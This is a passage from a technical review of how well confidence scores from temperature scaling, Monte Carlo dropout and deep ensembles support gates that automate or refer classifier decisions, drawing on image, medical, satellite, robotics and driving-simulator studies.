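On images, temperature scaling improved calibration at every level of distortion, but far less as the distortion grew. The ensembles were the best calibrated under heavy distortion. At the upper quartile on ImageNet, their expected calibration error (ECE) was less than half that of either other method. They had no such lead under mild distortion. At the lower quartile on CIFAR-10, the ensemble's ECE was 0.031, compared with 0.022 for temperature scaling.

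On ImageNet, dropout beat temperature scaling on ECE but not on the other scores, although Ovadia and colleagues conclude that dropout was consistently better on images. Dropout's median Brier score was 0.754, worse than 0.726 for the scaled network and 0.733 for the unscaled one. Its confidence matched its accuracy better, but its predictions as a whole were less useful. A gate needs both well-matched confidence and useful predictions, so ECE alone overstates dropout's value as a gate here.

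The comparison is also uneven because Ovadia and colleagues scaled the single network but not the ensemble or the dropout average, so the table doesn't show how a scaled ensemble would have performed. The ensemble's ten networks also make it a much bigger model than the single network. To check whether size alone explained the result, they doubled the number of filters in the single CIFAR-10 network and found no improvement under moderate or strong distortion. This doesn't fully answer the objection of Abe and colleagues, who compared ensembles with single networks of equal accuracy. The wider network was no more accurate than the ordinary one on the distorted images, so it didn't match the ensemble's accuracy.

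*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* repeated the CIFAR-10 test in 2026 with a different residual network, four ensemble members and four dropout passes. On clean images, ECE was 0.034 for the single network, 0.021 for dropout and 0.007 for the ensemble. At the strongest distortion, it rose to 0.323, 0.251 and 0.206. The methods ranked in the same order as before, but even the ensemble's confidence differed from its accuracy by more than 20 percentage points on average, and its accuracy was 57.5%. A gate that treats such scores as probabilities would automate many wrong answers. The test did not include temperature scaling, and dropout was switched on only after training, which the Bayesian derivation does not cover.

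Ovadia and colleagues ran two further tests that mixed in inputs from unknown classes. They trained a text classifier on ten newsgroup subjects, then added posts on ten other subjects or sentences from an unrelated collection. At a given confidence threshold, the ensemble's accepted answers were right more often than those of any other method. The ensemble was also the only method with consistently higher predictive entropy on the unseen subjects. Temperature scaling barely raised uncertainty on them. Dropout, with only five passes, separated them from familiar posts better than the unscaled network did.

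In the other test, networks learned to recognise ten classes of bacteria from DNA sequences and were then also tested on 60 others. The ensemble again came first, followed by dropout and then scaling. But even with the ensemble, fewer than 65% of the answers with a confidence of 0.9 or more were right. This share depends on how much of the test data comes from unknown bacteria, since every answer about them is wrong. A gate with a threshold of 0.9 would not be safe for any plausible mix of known and unknown bacteria.

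### Why scaling can help or harm under shift

On the advertising data, temperature scaling made the network's calibration worse at both the median and the upper quartile. The ensemble was no better calibrated than the single network, although it had the best Brier score at most levels of shift. Dropout had the lowest ECE, and it also had the best Brier score once more than about 60% of the categorical values were random.

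A likely explanation for the harm is the direction of the correction. One temperature moves all confidences the same way, and the familiar data decide which way that is. Two invented two-class networks show the consequences:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar cases: accuracy | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Familiar cases: confidence before scaling | 0.982 | 0.881 |
| Fitted temperature | 1.82 | 0.68 |
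| Shifted cases: accuracy | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Shifted cases: confidence before scaling | 0.953 | 0.818 |
| Shifted cases: confidence after scaling | 0.839 | 0.901 |

Scaling makes both networks perfectly calibrated on familiar data. Network A starts out overconfident on familiar cases, so scaling lowers its confidence everywhere, which also happens to close nearly half the gap between confidence and accuracy on shifted cases. Network B starts out underconfident on familiar cases, so scaling raises its confidence, and the gap on shifted cases grows from 12 to 20 percentage points. Ovadia and colleagues don't report the temperature for the advertising model, but this pattern would produce their result.

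This matters more now than it did in 2017, when Guo and colleagues worked mostly with networks like A. The early tests on distorted images also used mostly networks of this kind. An operator with one of the newer, underconfident networks can't count on the same accidental benefit. It helps to check whether the fitted temperature is above or below 1 before relying on scaling under shift.

### Natural shifts

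Random noise and blur are easy to generate, but hospitals more often face a new scanner or a different population. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026), a review of 78 studies, found that only 19 reported any measure of calibration. Among these, the median ECE was 0.08 on internal test sets and 0.17 under shift, such as on another vendor's machine. Temperature scaling reduced ECE by a median of 56% in the studies that used it.

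The broadest test on natural shifts comes from Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* They trained 420 models for eight tasks. Four are medical:

- breast density on mammograms, tested on images from other scanners
- chest X-rays, tested on a second large collection
- diabetic eye disease, tested on images from other countries and equipment
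- tissue slides, tested on two hospitals that did not contribute training data

The other four use ordinary images. They include pictures from wildlife cameras in new places, and sketches and paintings of objects that the models had learned to recognise from photographs. For each task, Roschewitz and colleagues trained six network designs from scratch with five training losses. They also used these losses to train four or five foundation models, which are large networks already trained on broad image collections.

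Ordinary temperature scaling left substantial error under these shifts, but a simple change to the fit reduced it on all eight tasks. Roschewitz and colleagues enlarged the validation set by about a tenth with photographs of textures, such as fabrics and surfaces, that were unrelated to mammograms or wildlife. They gave each photograph an artificial label that assigned equal probability to all classes, then fitted the temperature to the combined set.

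With temperature scaling, pictures of fabric can improve confidence on mammograms only by changing the fitted temperature. The textures are labelled with equal probabilities, so confident predictions on them increase the loss, and a higher temperature reduces it. In network A, all familiar cases have a logit gap of 4. If the textures have the same gap and there is one for every ten familiar cases, the fitted temperature rises from 1.82 to 2.17. Confidence on shifted cases then falls from 0.839 to 0.800, closer to the accuracy of 0.70. Confidence on familiar cases also falls, from 0.90, which matched their accuracy exactly, to 0.864.

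Roschewitz and colleagues observed this trade-off in several of the tasks. The textures improved calibration on shifted images but often worsened it on familiar ones. Other recalibration methods benefited similarly, and the methods did not differ significantly once all of them used the textures. Plain temperature scaling with textures did at least as well as one of them, a recent method designed for shifted data that computes a separate temperature for each image. Another method adjusts the temperature according to how far an image lies from known images in the network's internal features. It gave clear gains on mammograms, worsened some results on tissue slides and changed little on several other tasks.

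Roschewitz and colleagues found that fine-tuned foundation models were better calibrated than networks trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted images, regardless of the recalibration method. They compared two versions of the same Vision Transformer, only one of them pretrained, and attributed the gain to pretraining rather than size. Minderer and colleagues found that the amount of pretraining hardly affected calibration, but their models had all seen at least the 1.3 million images of ImageNet. Roschewitz and colleagues compared pretraining with none, on tasks where the training set was sometimes below 40,000 images. The findings are compatible, since some pretraining can improve calibration a great deal even if more of it makes little difference.

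### Averaging and the trade-off between familiar and shifted data

Roschewitz and colleagues also built ensembles of three randomly chosen models. Some mixed several network designs, so they were probably more varied than a standard deep ensemble. With every recalibration method, the ensembles were better calibrated under shift than their members. Ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models gave the best results overall. The study did not include Monte Carlo dropout.

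The order of scaling and averaging systematically affected ECE. Fitting one temperature after averaging generally gave the lower ECE on familiar images, while scaling each member first gave the lower ECE on shifted images. Rahaman and Thiery had advised against scaling first, because the average of calibrated members is underconfident. Their finding is consistent with this one, because if an ensemble is underconfident on familiar data, its accuracy can fall somewhat before it becomes overconfident.

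Adding textures did not help ensembles. On the eye, mammogram and tissue tasks, it often made calibration worse under shift, and even more so on familiar data. Roschewitz and colleagues don't give a reason, but averaging already lowers confidence, and adding textures may lower it too much.

All these methods improve calibration under shift by lowering confidence on every case, which also sends more familiar cases to review than necessary. Whether those extra reviews are worthwhile depends on the stakes of the decision and how often shifted cases arrive.

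The benefit disappears if the operator of a two-class gate sets the threshold from labelled familiar cases, because this choice of threshold cancels any change of temperature. Including textures in the data used to fit the temperature can therefore protect such a gate only if its threshold stays fixed, for example because it comes from the cost ratio. Setting the threshold from familiar cases does not necessarily cancel the effect of averaging predictions, because averaging can change which cases rank highest.

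### Satellite images under cloud

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) show how far the standard remedies can fall short. They tested 16 pretrained image models on four satellite and aerial classification tasks, keeping each model fixed and training only a final linear layer on its outputs. They fitted temperatures on 400 clean images per task and tested the effect of adding artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five strengths.

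At the middle strength of cloud, mean accuracy fell from 84% to 34%. Scaling had improved calibration on the clean images, but at this strength of cloud it slightly raised average ECE, from 0.400 to 0.403 for models pretrained on satellite or aerial images and from 0.241 to 0.251 for models pretrained on ordinary photographs. Nearly all the models were overconfident under cloud, so the rise in ECE means that scaling tended to raise their confidence, as in network B.

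Ensembles of five helped somewhat under moderate cloud but left most of the calibration error. For one model, the ensemble lowered ECE by 0.026 at the middle strength and raised it by 0.027 at the highest. This is a weak test of deep ensembles because the members shared every layer except the last. Training a single linear layer is a convex problem, so different random starts tend to reach nearly the same solution, and the members then disagree too little to reveal much uncertainty. Replacing the linear layer with a Gaussian-process layer roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled ECE on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108. Roschewitz and colleagues found the same trade-off with textures, though their method was entirely different.

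A model's calibration on clean images also barely predicted its calibration under cloud. The rank correlation between the two was 0.07 at the middle strength, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On ImageNet, by contrast, Minderer and colleagues had found that the best-calibrated families stayed among the best on shifted images. Measurement may explain part of the disagreement. Lehmann and colleagues' models had very similar ECEs on clean data, about 0.03 to 0.04 on average, and three of the four test sets had only about 1,000 images. With 15 bins, sampling noise alone could change much of the clean-data ranking.

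Lehmann and colleagues then let the models refer the 10% of images with the lowest confidence. The gain in accuracy shrank towards zero as the distortions grew, which they take as evidence that referral cannot remove confident errors. However, low accuracy also limits the possible gain. At the highest cloud strength only 15% of answers were right, so even a perfect ranking could raise accuracy to no more than 16.7% by referring a tenth of the cases. Their other measure, which compares the whole risk–coverage curve with that of a perfect ranking, is more informative. The excess area rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 at the middle strength of cloud. The scores had become worse at ranking the cases as well as too high, and changing the threshold cannot correct the ranking.

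## Experiments that score the decision to act or refer

A gate can make the same decisions from very different confidence values, so some researchers score the decisions instead of the calibration. They count the wrong answers among the cases each method lets through.

Gates can be compared fairly only at equal coverage, meaning that each automates the same share of cases. Entropy, variance and top-class confidence have different scales, so the same cut-off means something different for each. Suppose one gate automates 60 of 100 cases and gets 2 wrong, while another automates 90 and gets 5 wrong. The first looks safer, but a stricter threshold might bring the second down to 60 cases with 1 error. Researchers therefore set a separate threshold for each score to equalize coverage, then compare the errors.

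### Summarising all thresholds in one number

An operator runs a gate at one threshold, but a benchmark needs a single figure that covers all thresholds, usually the area under the risk–coverage curve. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) shows that this area gives too much weight to a few confident errors. Selective risk is calculated only over automated cases, so a single error dominates it when coverage is very low.

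Suppose 1,000 cases are ranked by confidence. An error in first place adds 0.0075 to the area, and an error in 500th place adds 0.0007, about a tenth as much. A ratio of two to one would be more natural, because the first-place error is accepted at every coverage and the 500th-place error at every coverage above a half. The rescaled area that Cattelan and Silva used for ImageNet classifiers weights errors the same way as the original area.

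Traub and colleagues instead divide the errors that get through by the number of all cases, including the referred ones. For a model with accuracy a, the area under the new curve is

(1 − AUROC) · a(1 − a) + (1 − a)²/2.

This measure is the share of all cases that end up as undetected errors, averaged over all coverage levels. Better accuracy and better ranking both lower it. The older area measure can get worse when accuracy and ranking improve. On CIFAR-10, it scored the predictive entropy of Monte Carlo dropout better than a rival method that had higher accuracy and better ranking. A handful of very confident errors, out of the rival's 446, decided the result. Most of the images behind those few errors were ambiguous or mislabelled.

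Traub and colleagues compared 13 scores on six datasets, and the new measure changed the top three on five of them. The table gives average undetected errors per 1,000 cases on familiar data for four of the scores and five of the datasets:

| Data | Plain confidence | Temperature-scaled confidence | Dropout, averaged confidence | Dropout, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras | 48.0 | 48.2 | 42.8 | 43.7 |
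| Objects (BREEDS) | 6.86 | 6.86 | 6.89 | 7.28 |
| Tissue slides | 8.13 | 8.13 | 5.64 | 6.13 |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.6 | 54.8 | 53.1 | 59.4 |
| House numbers | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.40 | 3.55 |

Temperature scaling changed almost nothing, consistent with Rabanser and Papernot's measurements on CIFAR-100. Dropout clearly helped on the wildlife pictures and tissue slides but made little difference elsewhere. Some of that gain may come from better answers, since averaging over passes can change the predicted class. Mutual information did worse than averaged confidence in every row, as expected of a score that doesn't account for noise. On tissue slides from a different source, dropout lost its advantage, with 95.1 undetected errors per 1,000 compared with 91.3 for plain confidence. The benchmark did not include deep ensembles.

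### Seven scores for one robot

Gaus and colleagues asked how often a different score would change what a robot does. Their networks recognised human activities from short sequences of sensor data in three datasets:

| Dataset | Classes | Test sequences | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGO4D (first-person recordings) | 7 | 1,875 | 63.5% |
| iAssist (motion sensors and gaze) | 8 | 6,514 | 96.5% |
| GTEA (activities with gaze data) | 20 | 1,954 | about 46% |

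They tried seven scores. Four came from a single forward pass: entropy, the margin between the two largest probabilities, and two close relatives of top-class confidence called least confidence and variation ratio. Two more came from 30 dropout passes, and the last was the entropy of a three-member ensemble. For EGO4D, they report how well each score separated right answers from wrong ones, and how often its gate made the same choice as a gate that used plain entropy at the same coverage:

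| Score | AUROC | Same choice as entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.666 | – |
| Margin | 0.666 | 97.9% |
| Variation ratio | 0.666 | 97.8% |
| Least confidence | 0.666 | 97.9% |
| Dropout, predictive entropy | 0.647 | 98.1% |
| Dropout, variance between passes | 0.660 | 99.2% |
| Ensemble, entropy | 0.673 | 99.5% |

Gaus and colleagues conclude that the scores are practically interchangeable once a model is accurate enough. Agreement of 98% is strong evidence for that at high coverage but weaker at low coverage. When two gates automate the same number of cases and disagree on 2% of all cases, each accepts 1% that the other refers. On EGO4D that is about 19 sequences, so the gates' error rates can differ by at most 1.3 percentage points if they automate 1,500 sequences, but by up to 10 points if they automate only 188. Gaus and colleagues observed much smaller differences, with accuracy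 among automated cases changing by less than half a point when they switched from entropy to margin.

The threshold had a far larger effect than the choice of score. Automating only the most confident 10% of EGO4D sequences cut the error rate from 36.5% to 19.9%. This comparison slightly favors the threshold, because referring nine cases in ten changes the error rate a lot with any score that ranks cases better than chance. The operator also has to pay for those referrals, whereas a better score removes errors without adding referrals. About one in five of the automated answers was still wrong, so if an error cost 20 times as much as a referral, referring these cases too would be cheaper.

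With plain entropy, the EGO4D model averages 144.0 undetected errors per 1,000 sequences. By the formula from Traub and colleagues, the ensemble's better ranking would lower that to 142.4, while one extra percentage point of accuracy would lower it to 139.5. Agreement between gates doesn't measure gains in accuracy, which are usually the main benefit of an ensemble, because it compares only which cases the gates accept.

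### How accurate the model must be first

To find out when an uncertainty score starts to be useful, Gaus and colleagues trained the same network on between 5% and 70% of the training data, three times at each size. They used the Spearman correlation between uncertainty and errors to measure how well the scores ranked errors. A model counted as competent when this correlation was reliably above zero in all three runs and varied little between them. Models reached this point at about 33% accuracy on GTEA, 58% on EGO4D and 70% on iAssist. Below these accuracies, the correlation was weak and changed from run to run.

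The floors differ so much that they can't serve as a general rule, and passing one is a low bar, since a correlation barely above zero is enough. The correlation also depends on how many errors there are to rank. For an error rate e and scores without ties,

correlation = √(12·e(1 − e)) · (AUROC − 0.5).

When Gaus and colleagues removed half the frames from each test sequence, the correlations were similar, at 0.302 on EGO4D, 0.368 on iAssist and 0.278 on GTEA. These correspond to AUROCs of about 0.68, 0.93 and 0.66, so the iAssist gate was much better at finding errors than the other two.

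The error rates from this test are hard to believe. With a threshold meant to automate 80% of clean cases, the error rate on EGO4D reportedly fell from 38.8% to 11.5%. At 80% coverage, even a perfect ranking would have left an error rate of 23.5%. To reach 11.5%, the gate must have automated fewer than 70% of the sequences, yet the sequences' average entropy had hardly risen. On GTEA the error rate reportedly stayed at 56% with the gate, although the scores ranked errors about as well as on EGO4D. Without the coverage that each gate reached, these figures are weak evidence of how gates cope with missing frames.

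### Simulated collisions and the fallback

Gaus and colleagues also connected the EGO4D gate to a simulated robot that had to pass through a narrow gap by going left, straight or right. A wrong manoeuvre could cause a collision, and a referred case triggered a cautious fallback with a fixed penalty. They used three trained networks, with 20 random scenes for each.

As they loosened the threshold, the collision rate rose from 7.2% to 35.2% and the average cost from 1.52 to 3.73. They then compared four scores, including dropout entropy but not the ensemble, with the robot acting alone in about 40% of cases. All four scores gave almost the same collision rate. Varying the cost of a collision relative to a referral changed their order little.

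Changing the fallback had a larger effect. When the robot drove straight ahead instead of waiting safely, costs and collisions rose substantially, whichever score was used. The expected harm from a fallback, like that from reviewers' mistakes, should be counted against referral, and the gate should then refer fewer cases.

The simulation is very stylised. It turns activity labels into manoeuvres by numbering the seven classes and taking the remainder after division by three, so an activity has no meaningful connection to the direction the robot takes, and some wrong labels lead to the right manoeuvre by accident. Each episode is a single decision, whereas a real robot's early mistakes can make later ones more likely. The results support the claim that similar decisions have similar consequences, but the collision rates don't predict anything about a real robot.

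### Calibration methods that weaken a gate

Gaus and colleagues compared scores from models trained in the ordinary way. The choice matters more when the method changes the training. In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tested several training methods used to improve calibration and found that most made it harder to tell right answers from wrong ones.

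The clearest example is a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10. Training with Mixup lowered ECE from 4.14% to 2.97% but lowered AUROC from 0.908 to 0.869. Label smoothing, which moves some of each label's probability from the correct class to the others, lowered AUROC to 0.819. Focal loss, which gives less weight to easy examples, lowered ECE to 1.60% and left AUROC almost unchanged at 0.907.

These methods reduce overconfidence by penalising high confidence on every case. This brings average confidence closer to accuracy, but it also lowers confidence in many correct answers, leaving them with scores similar to those of wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues found that label smoothing and Mixup reduced the CIFAR-10 network's overall calibration error but made its correct answers underconfident.

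One of their main measures, the area that Traub and colleagues criticise, exaggerates the harm. With label smoothing, it rose from 9.9 to 24.5 (in thousandths), an increase of almost 150%. Their published figures imply error rates of about 6% for both networks, which puts the increase in undetected errors at roughly two thirds. That is still a serious loss for a method meant to make confidence more trustworthy.

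On CIFAR-100, however, Mixup improved the area under the risk–coverage curve for three of the four network designs, mainly because it made the networks more accurate. A gate built on those networks could let fewer errors through even if it were slightly worse at ranking correct predictions above wrong ones.

In these tests, temperature scaling fitted on validation data made right and wrong answers slightly harder to separate. Even a temperature chosen on the test images to give the best possible result brought only a negligible gain. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024), a follow-up, reports that several popular methods for detecting out-of-distribution inputs also made ordinary mistakes harder to catch, including on ImageNet.

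### Referring pixels in retinal images

A segmentation model labels every pixel of an image, so a gate can refer some parts to a person and accept the rest. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, Maganti (2026) trained a network to mark blood vessels in photographs of the retina. The main dataset, DRIVE, has 40 images: 16 for training, 4 for setting thresholds and temperatures, and 20 for testing.

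The study compares two measures of uncertainty. One is the mutual information across 30 dropout passes. The other, test-time augmentation, runs the network on six flipped or rotated copies of the image, realigns the outputs and computes their variance. This variance separated wrong pixels from right ones with an AUROC of 0.881, against 0.722 for dropout. Maganti suggests that errors cluster along vessel edges and thin vessels, where a rotation can easily change the prediction.

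The comparison puts dropout at an unnecessary disadvantage, because the network had dropout only before its last layer, the most limiting placement, and the score was mutual information, which ignores noise in the data. The dropout figure also varies within the paper. A second table gives 0.838 for 30 passes, which would shrink the gap from 0.16 to 0.04.

Maganti also tried multiplying the uncertainty by a term that is largest when the average probability is near one half. When the gate referred 10% of pixels, dropout disagreement alone lowered the error rate among accepted pixels by 14.7%. Adding the term raised the reduction to 38.6%, and using test-time augmentation instead of dropout, with the same term, raised it to 43.2%. Most of the improvement came from adding the ordinary predicted probability, and only a little from replacing dropout. The next step would be to test a gate that uses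 only the probability from a single pass, since Maganti did not give the single-pass network an uncertainty score.

The largest reduction, 79.5%, came from test-time augmentation with a rule that refers the most uncertain quarter of each image. Errors among accepted pixels fell from 6.4% to 1.3%. A quarter of every image is a lot to check, and no clinician took part, so the study doesn't show whether people could usefully review such scattered fragments.

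Temperature scaling did not improve referral. The AUROC stayed at 0.722 for dropout and 0.881 for test-time augmentation, and the ECE rose from 0.035 to 0.043 and 0.039. The AUROC could not change, because the scaling left the uncertainty maps as they were. The rise in ECE is more surprising. It may have come from fitting the temperature on only four images, or from the training loss, which gave vessel pixels four times the usual weight. That weighting tends to push all vessel probabilities up, and a temperature can't correct a bias towards one class because it only moves probabilities towards or away from one half. Since scaling failed to improve calibration here, the experiment cannot show how better calibration would have affected referral.

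Maganti's further claim that uncertainty is most reliable on unfamiliar data, where it matters most for a gate, holds for two other retinal collections but not in general. The AUROC on those collections was 0.846 and 0.835, compared with 0.850 on DRIVE. But when mild noise and blur were added, the reduction in the error rate fell from 45.6% to 7.9%.

### Whether calibration and good referral conflict

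Maganti goes further and argues that calibration and good referral are contradictory aims except in trivial cases, because a low ECE needs errors spread across the confidence bins, while referral needs them concentrated among the uncertain cases.

The argument is wrong about what calibration requires. In a calibrated model, 1% of answers with a confidence of 0.99 are wrong, as are 40% of answers with a confidence of 0.60, so errors are more common where confidence is low. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model labels 900 pixels with a confidence of 0.99 and 100 with a confidence of 0.60. It makes 9 errors in the first group and 40 in the second. Referring the second group catches 40 of the 49 errors by reviewing a tenth of the pixels, and the ECE is zero.

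There is a real limit, but it is mild. With two classes, top-class confidence never falls below 0.5, so a calibrated score can't mark a group of answers as certainly wrong. The best it can do is give 0.5 to a group twice as large as the number of errors and 1 to everything else. For an error rate e, the AUROC is then

(1 − 1.5e) / (1 − e).

At Maganti's error rate of 6.4%, that comes to 0.97, well above the 0.88 of the best score in the study.

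Calibration and the separation of correct from incorrect predictions can also improve together. Zhu and colleagues combined two training methods designed to find flat minima, meaning weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much. For the 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, the combination cut ECE from 4.14% to 0.50% and raised AUROC from 0.908 to 0.938. Both measures improved for all four network designs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Zhu and colleagues state that a lower ECE need not mean worse separation.

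Referral can even improve calibration. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) gives the example of a model whose scores are exactly right when one input feature is 1 and wrong when it is 0. A gate that accepts only cases where the feature is 1 leaves a perfectly calibrated set. The evidence supports only a weaker claim than Maganti's, that improving one property doesn't guarantee improving the other.

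### Warnings before a simulated crash

A self-driving car makes several decisions a second, so false alarms add up quickly, and its gate must raise the alarm early enough for a person or another system to take over. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal, 2018) tested dropout in a driving simulator. The network chose one of 200 steering angles from a camera image, with uncertainty estimated from 128 dropout passes per image.

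Researchers first judged by eye whether the steering angle chosen by the network was safe in 200 images. Of three uncertainty scores, mutual information was the best at separating safe angles from unsafe ones, with an AUROC of 0.77. With a suitable threshold, it caught 81% of the unsafe angles and flagged 28% of the safe ones. Total uncertainty, measured by entropy, is normally the better choice for gating ordinary classifications. It is probably less informative here because neighbouring steering angles differ by only a quarter of a degree, so a network can divide its probability among several of them and still steer safely.

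They then let the car drive until it crashed. Mutual information was above the threshold three seconds before 73% of crashes, compared with 28% of ordinary moments. In the five crashes they describe in detail, it first crossed the threshold between 3.5 and 7.5 seconds before impact.

A false-alarm rate of 28% would make the warning almost useless. Even if one moment in 100 came three seconds before a crash, far more than in ordinary driving, fewer than 3% of alarms would be genuine. The rates may also be optimistic, because Michelmore and colleagues chose the threshold on the same recordings that they used to measure the rates. A later paper, *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (2019), presents a framework that gives uncertainty estimates with statistical guarantees fixed in advance.

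In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) ran a larger test in the same simulator and included ensembles. Their 265 failures, in which the car left the road, came from drives in severe weather or darkness, drives in milder weather, and drives in sunshine by networks with deliberately introduced faults. The score was the variance of the predicted steering angle. They set each threshold from sunny drives, so they needed no examples of failures.

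The table gives precision (the share of alarms that were correct), then recall (the share of failures that came after an alarm). Both are averages over warnings one, two and three seconds before a failure.

| Source of failures | Dropout, 32 passes | Ensemble of 5 | Ensemble of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe weather or darkness | 22% / 96% | 42% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Milder weather | 26% / 83% | 91% / 89% | 91% / 90% |
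| Faulty networks | 63% / 95% | 100% / 92% | 98% / 93% |

Dropout and ensembles caught similar shares of the failures and differed mainly in false alarms. Averaged over the three sources, dropout gave 1.7 false alarms for every correct alarm, and the ensemble of five gave about 0.3. Dropout's precision was no better with 128 passes than with 32. Recall fell with distance for both methods, from 98% or more at one second to about 84% at three.

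In severe weather, 58% of the alarms from the ensembles of five and ten were false, although Grewal and colleagues write in their summary that ensembles detected most failures without any false alarms. An older method that checks only whether the camera image looks familiar had a precision of 72% and a recall of 95% in the same conditions. Its recall was only 57% on the faulty networks, where the images were normal.

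The comparison between dropout and ensembles also uses unequal alarm rates. Grewal and colleagues tried five thresholds for each method and reported the one that worked best on these failures. The expected false alarm rate at that threshold was 1% of normal one-second windows for dropout, or about one every 100 seconds, and 0.1% for the ensembles, or about one every 17 minutes. Dropout did worse at stricter thresholds on a measure that weights recall much more than precision, so the ensembles' advantage is probably real, but the table doesn't show how large it is at equal alarm rates.

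In both studies, the car did nothing when the alarm sounded. Grewal and colleagues cite earlier work in the simulator which found that three seconds was enough to avoid a failure at 30 miles per hour. The simulations did not test whether a person who had not been watching the road could take over in that time.

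## Tests on inputs unlike anything in training

A gate should refer an input for review if it resembles nothing in the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that the confidence of ReLU networks, a very common family, tends towards 1 as inputs move far enough away from that data. The proof explains much of what later experiments found.

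### Why confidence grows with distance

The proof concerns networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU is active when its input is positive, and it then outputs that input unchanged. Otherwise it outputs zero. The fully connected, convolutional and residual layers around it only multiply by fixed weights and add, so as long as the same ReLUs are active, every logit is a linear function of the network's input plus a constant. Each pattern of active ReLUs holds in one region of the input space, and the number of regions is finite.

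Multiply an input x by a growing number α, so that it moves away along a straight line. The regions are convex, which means that a line cannot return to a region it has left. With finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there on, the logit of class k is

z_k = α·s_k + a_k,

where s_k and a_k are fixed. If w is the class with the largest s_k, its confidence is

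p_w = 1 / (1 + Σ_j exp(−α(s_w − s_j) − (a_w − a_j))),

with the sum over the other classes. Every term in the sum shrinks to zero as α grows, so the confidence approaches 1. The only exceptions are directions in which two classes tie for the largest s_k, and in a normally trained network almost no direction does that. Class w wins because its logit grows fastest, whether or not it is a sensible answer.

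Dividing the logits by a temperature slows this growth but doesn't stop it. Suppose the gap between two logits is 0.5α + 1. At α = 10, the gap is 6 and the confidence is 0.998. A temperature of 2 lowers that to 0.953, but at α = 20 the scaled confidence rises to 0.996. At any fixed temperature, the confidence still approaches 1 as α grows.

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded. Hein and colleagues therefore measured how much they had to scale up images of random noise before a network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. They then moved the scaled images back into the valid pixel range. The digit network still had confidence above 95% on 98.7% of these images, and the CIFAR-10 network did on 99.9%.

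Numbers in a medical record have no such limit. A blood glucose value entered in milligrams per decilitre is 18 times too large if the model was trained on millimoles per litre. Checking that each value lies in a plausible range catches this kind of input more reliably than a confidence score does. The proof also doesn't cover Vision Transformers, because their attention layers are not piecewise linear, but this doesn't show that they are safe.

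*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) tested temperature scaling on noise images multiplied by 100. A network that separated two similar CIFAR-10 classes had an average confidence of 96.3% on familiar images and 98.9% on noise. Scaling lowered these to 90.5% and 97.6%. The AUROC for telling familiar images from noise was 0.113 before and after scaling, far worse than guessing, because noise usually got the higher score. For a network that separated two digits, scaling seemed to raise the AUROC from 0.002 to 0.451. With two classes, scaling can't change the order of the scores, so the rise probably happened because the computer rounded many scores to exactly 1 and AUROC counts a tie as half right.

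Temperature scaling also made little difference on less extreme inputs. For networks with ten or 100 classes, it changed the AUROC on images from other datasets by at most 0.004.

### Far from the data, averaging becomes a vote

Every ensemble member is also a ReLU network, and so is every dropout pass, since a mask only sets some units to zero. Far enough from the training data, each assigns almost all its probability to one class. The averaged confidence then approaches the share of members or passes that predict the most common class. For an ensemble of five, that share can be 1, 0.8, 0.6 and so on, so a gate with a threshold of 0.95 refers the input unless all five members predict the same class.

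With dropout, the gap between two logits grows at a different rate in each pass as an input moves away from the training data. Suppose the rates follow a normal distribution with an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. About 97.7% of them are positive, so the confidence levels off at 0.977 and the gate accepts the input. Moving the input further out doesn't lower the confidence, because the average gap and the spread of the gaps grow in proportion.

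Kristiadi and colleagues prove a similar limit for two-class networks whose weights have a Gaussian distribution instead of fixed values. The logit's mean and standard deviation both grow in proportion to distance, so the confidence stays below a ceiling that depends on the distribution. Giving only the last layer's weights such a distribution is enough for the limit to hold, and on the two CIFAR-10 classes it raised the AUROC for distant noise from 0.113 to 0.995.

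The ceiling on confidence can still be too high to be useful. With all ten digits, the last-layer version had an average confidence of 99.9% on noise and an AUROC of 0.096, while a version covering every layer had an AUROC of 0.973. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), a follow-up by the same researchers, makes the variance of the logit grow with the cube of the distance instead of the square. The standard deviation then grows faster than the average logit, so the prediction becomes as uncertain as possible far from the data.

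These repairs matter mainly for inputs far from the training data. In the first paper, the last-layer distribution raised the CIFAR-10 network's AUROC only from 0.919 to 0.927 when the task was to distinguish CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) concludes more broadly that uncertainty estimation with ReLU classifiers does not reliably detect out-of-distribution inputs.

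### Why members agree on a wrong answer

Requiring all ensemble members to agree protects the gate only if the members make different mistakes. Suppose five members of a two-class ensemble each pick an answer at random for an input from an unknown class. They all agree in 1 case out of 16, or about 6%. If something in the shared training data leads each member to the same answer with a probability of 0.9, they all agree in 59% of cases, and the gate automates all of those decisions.

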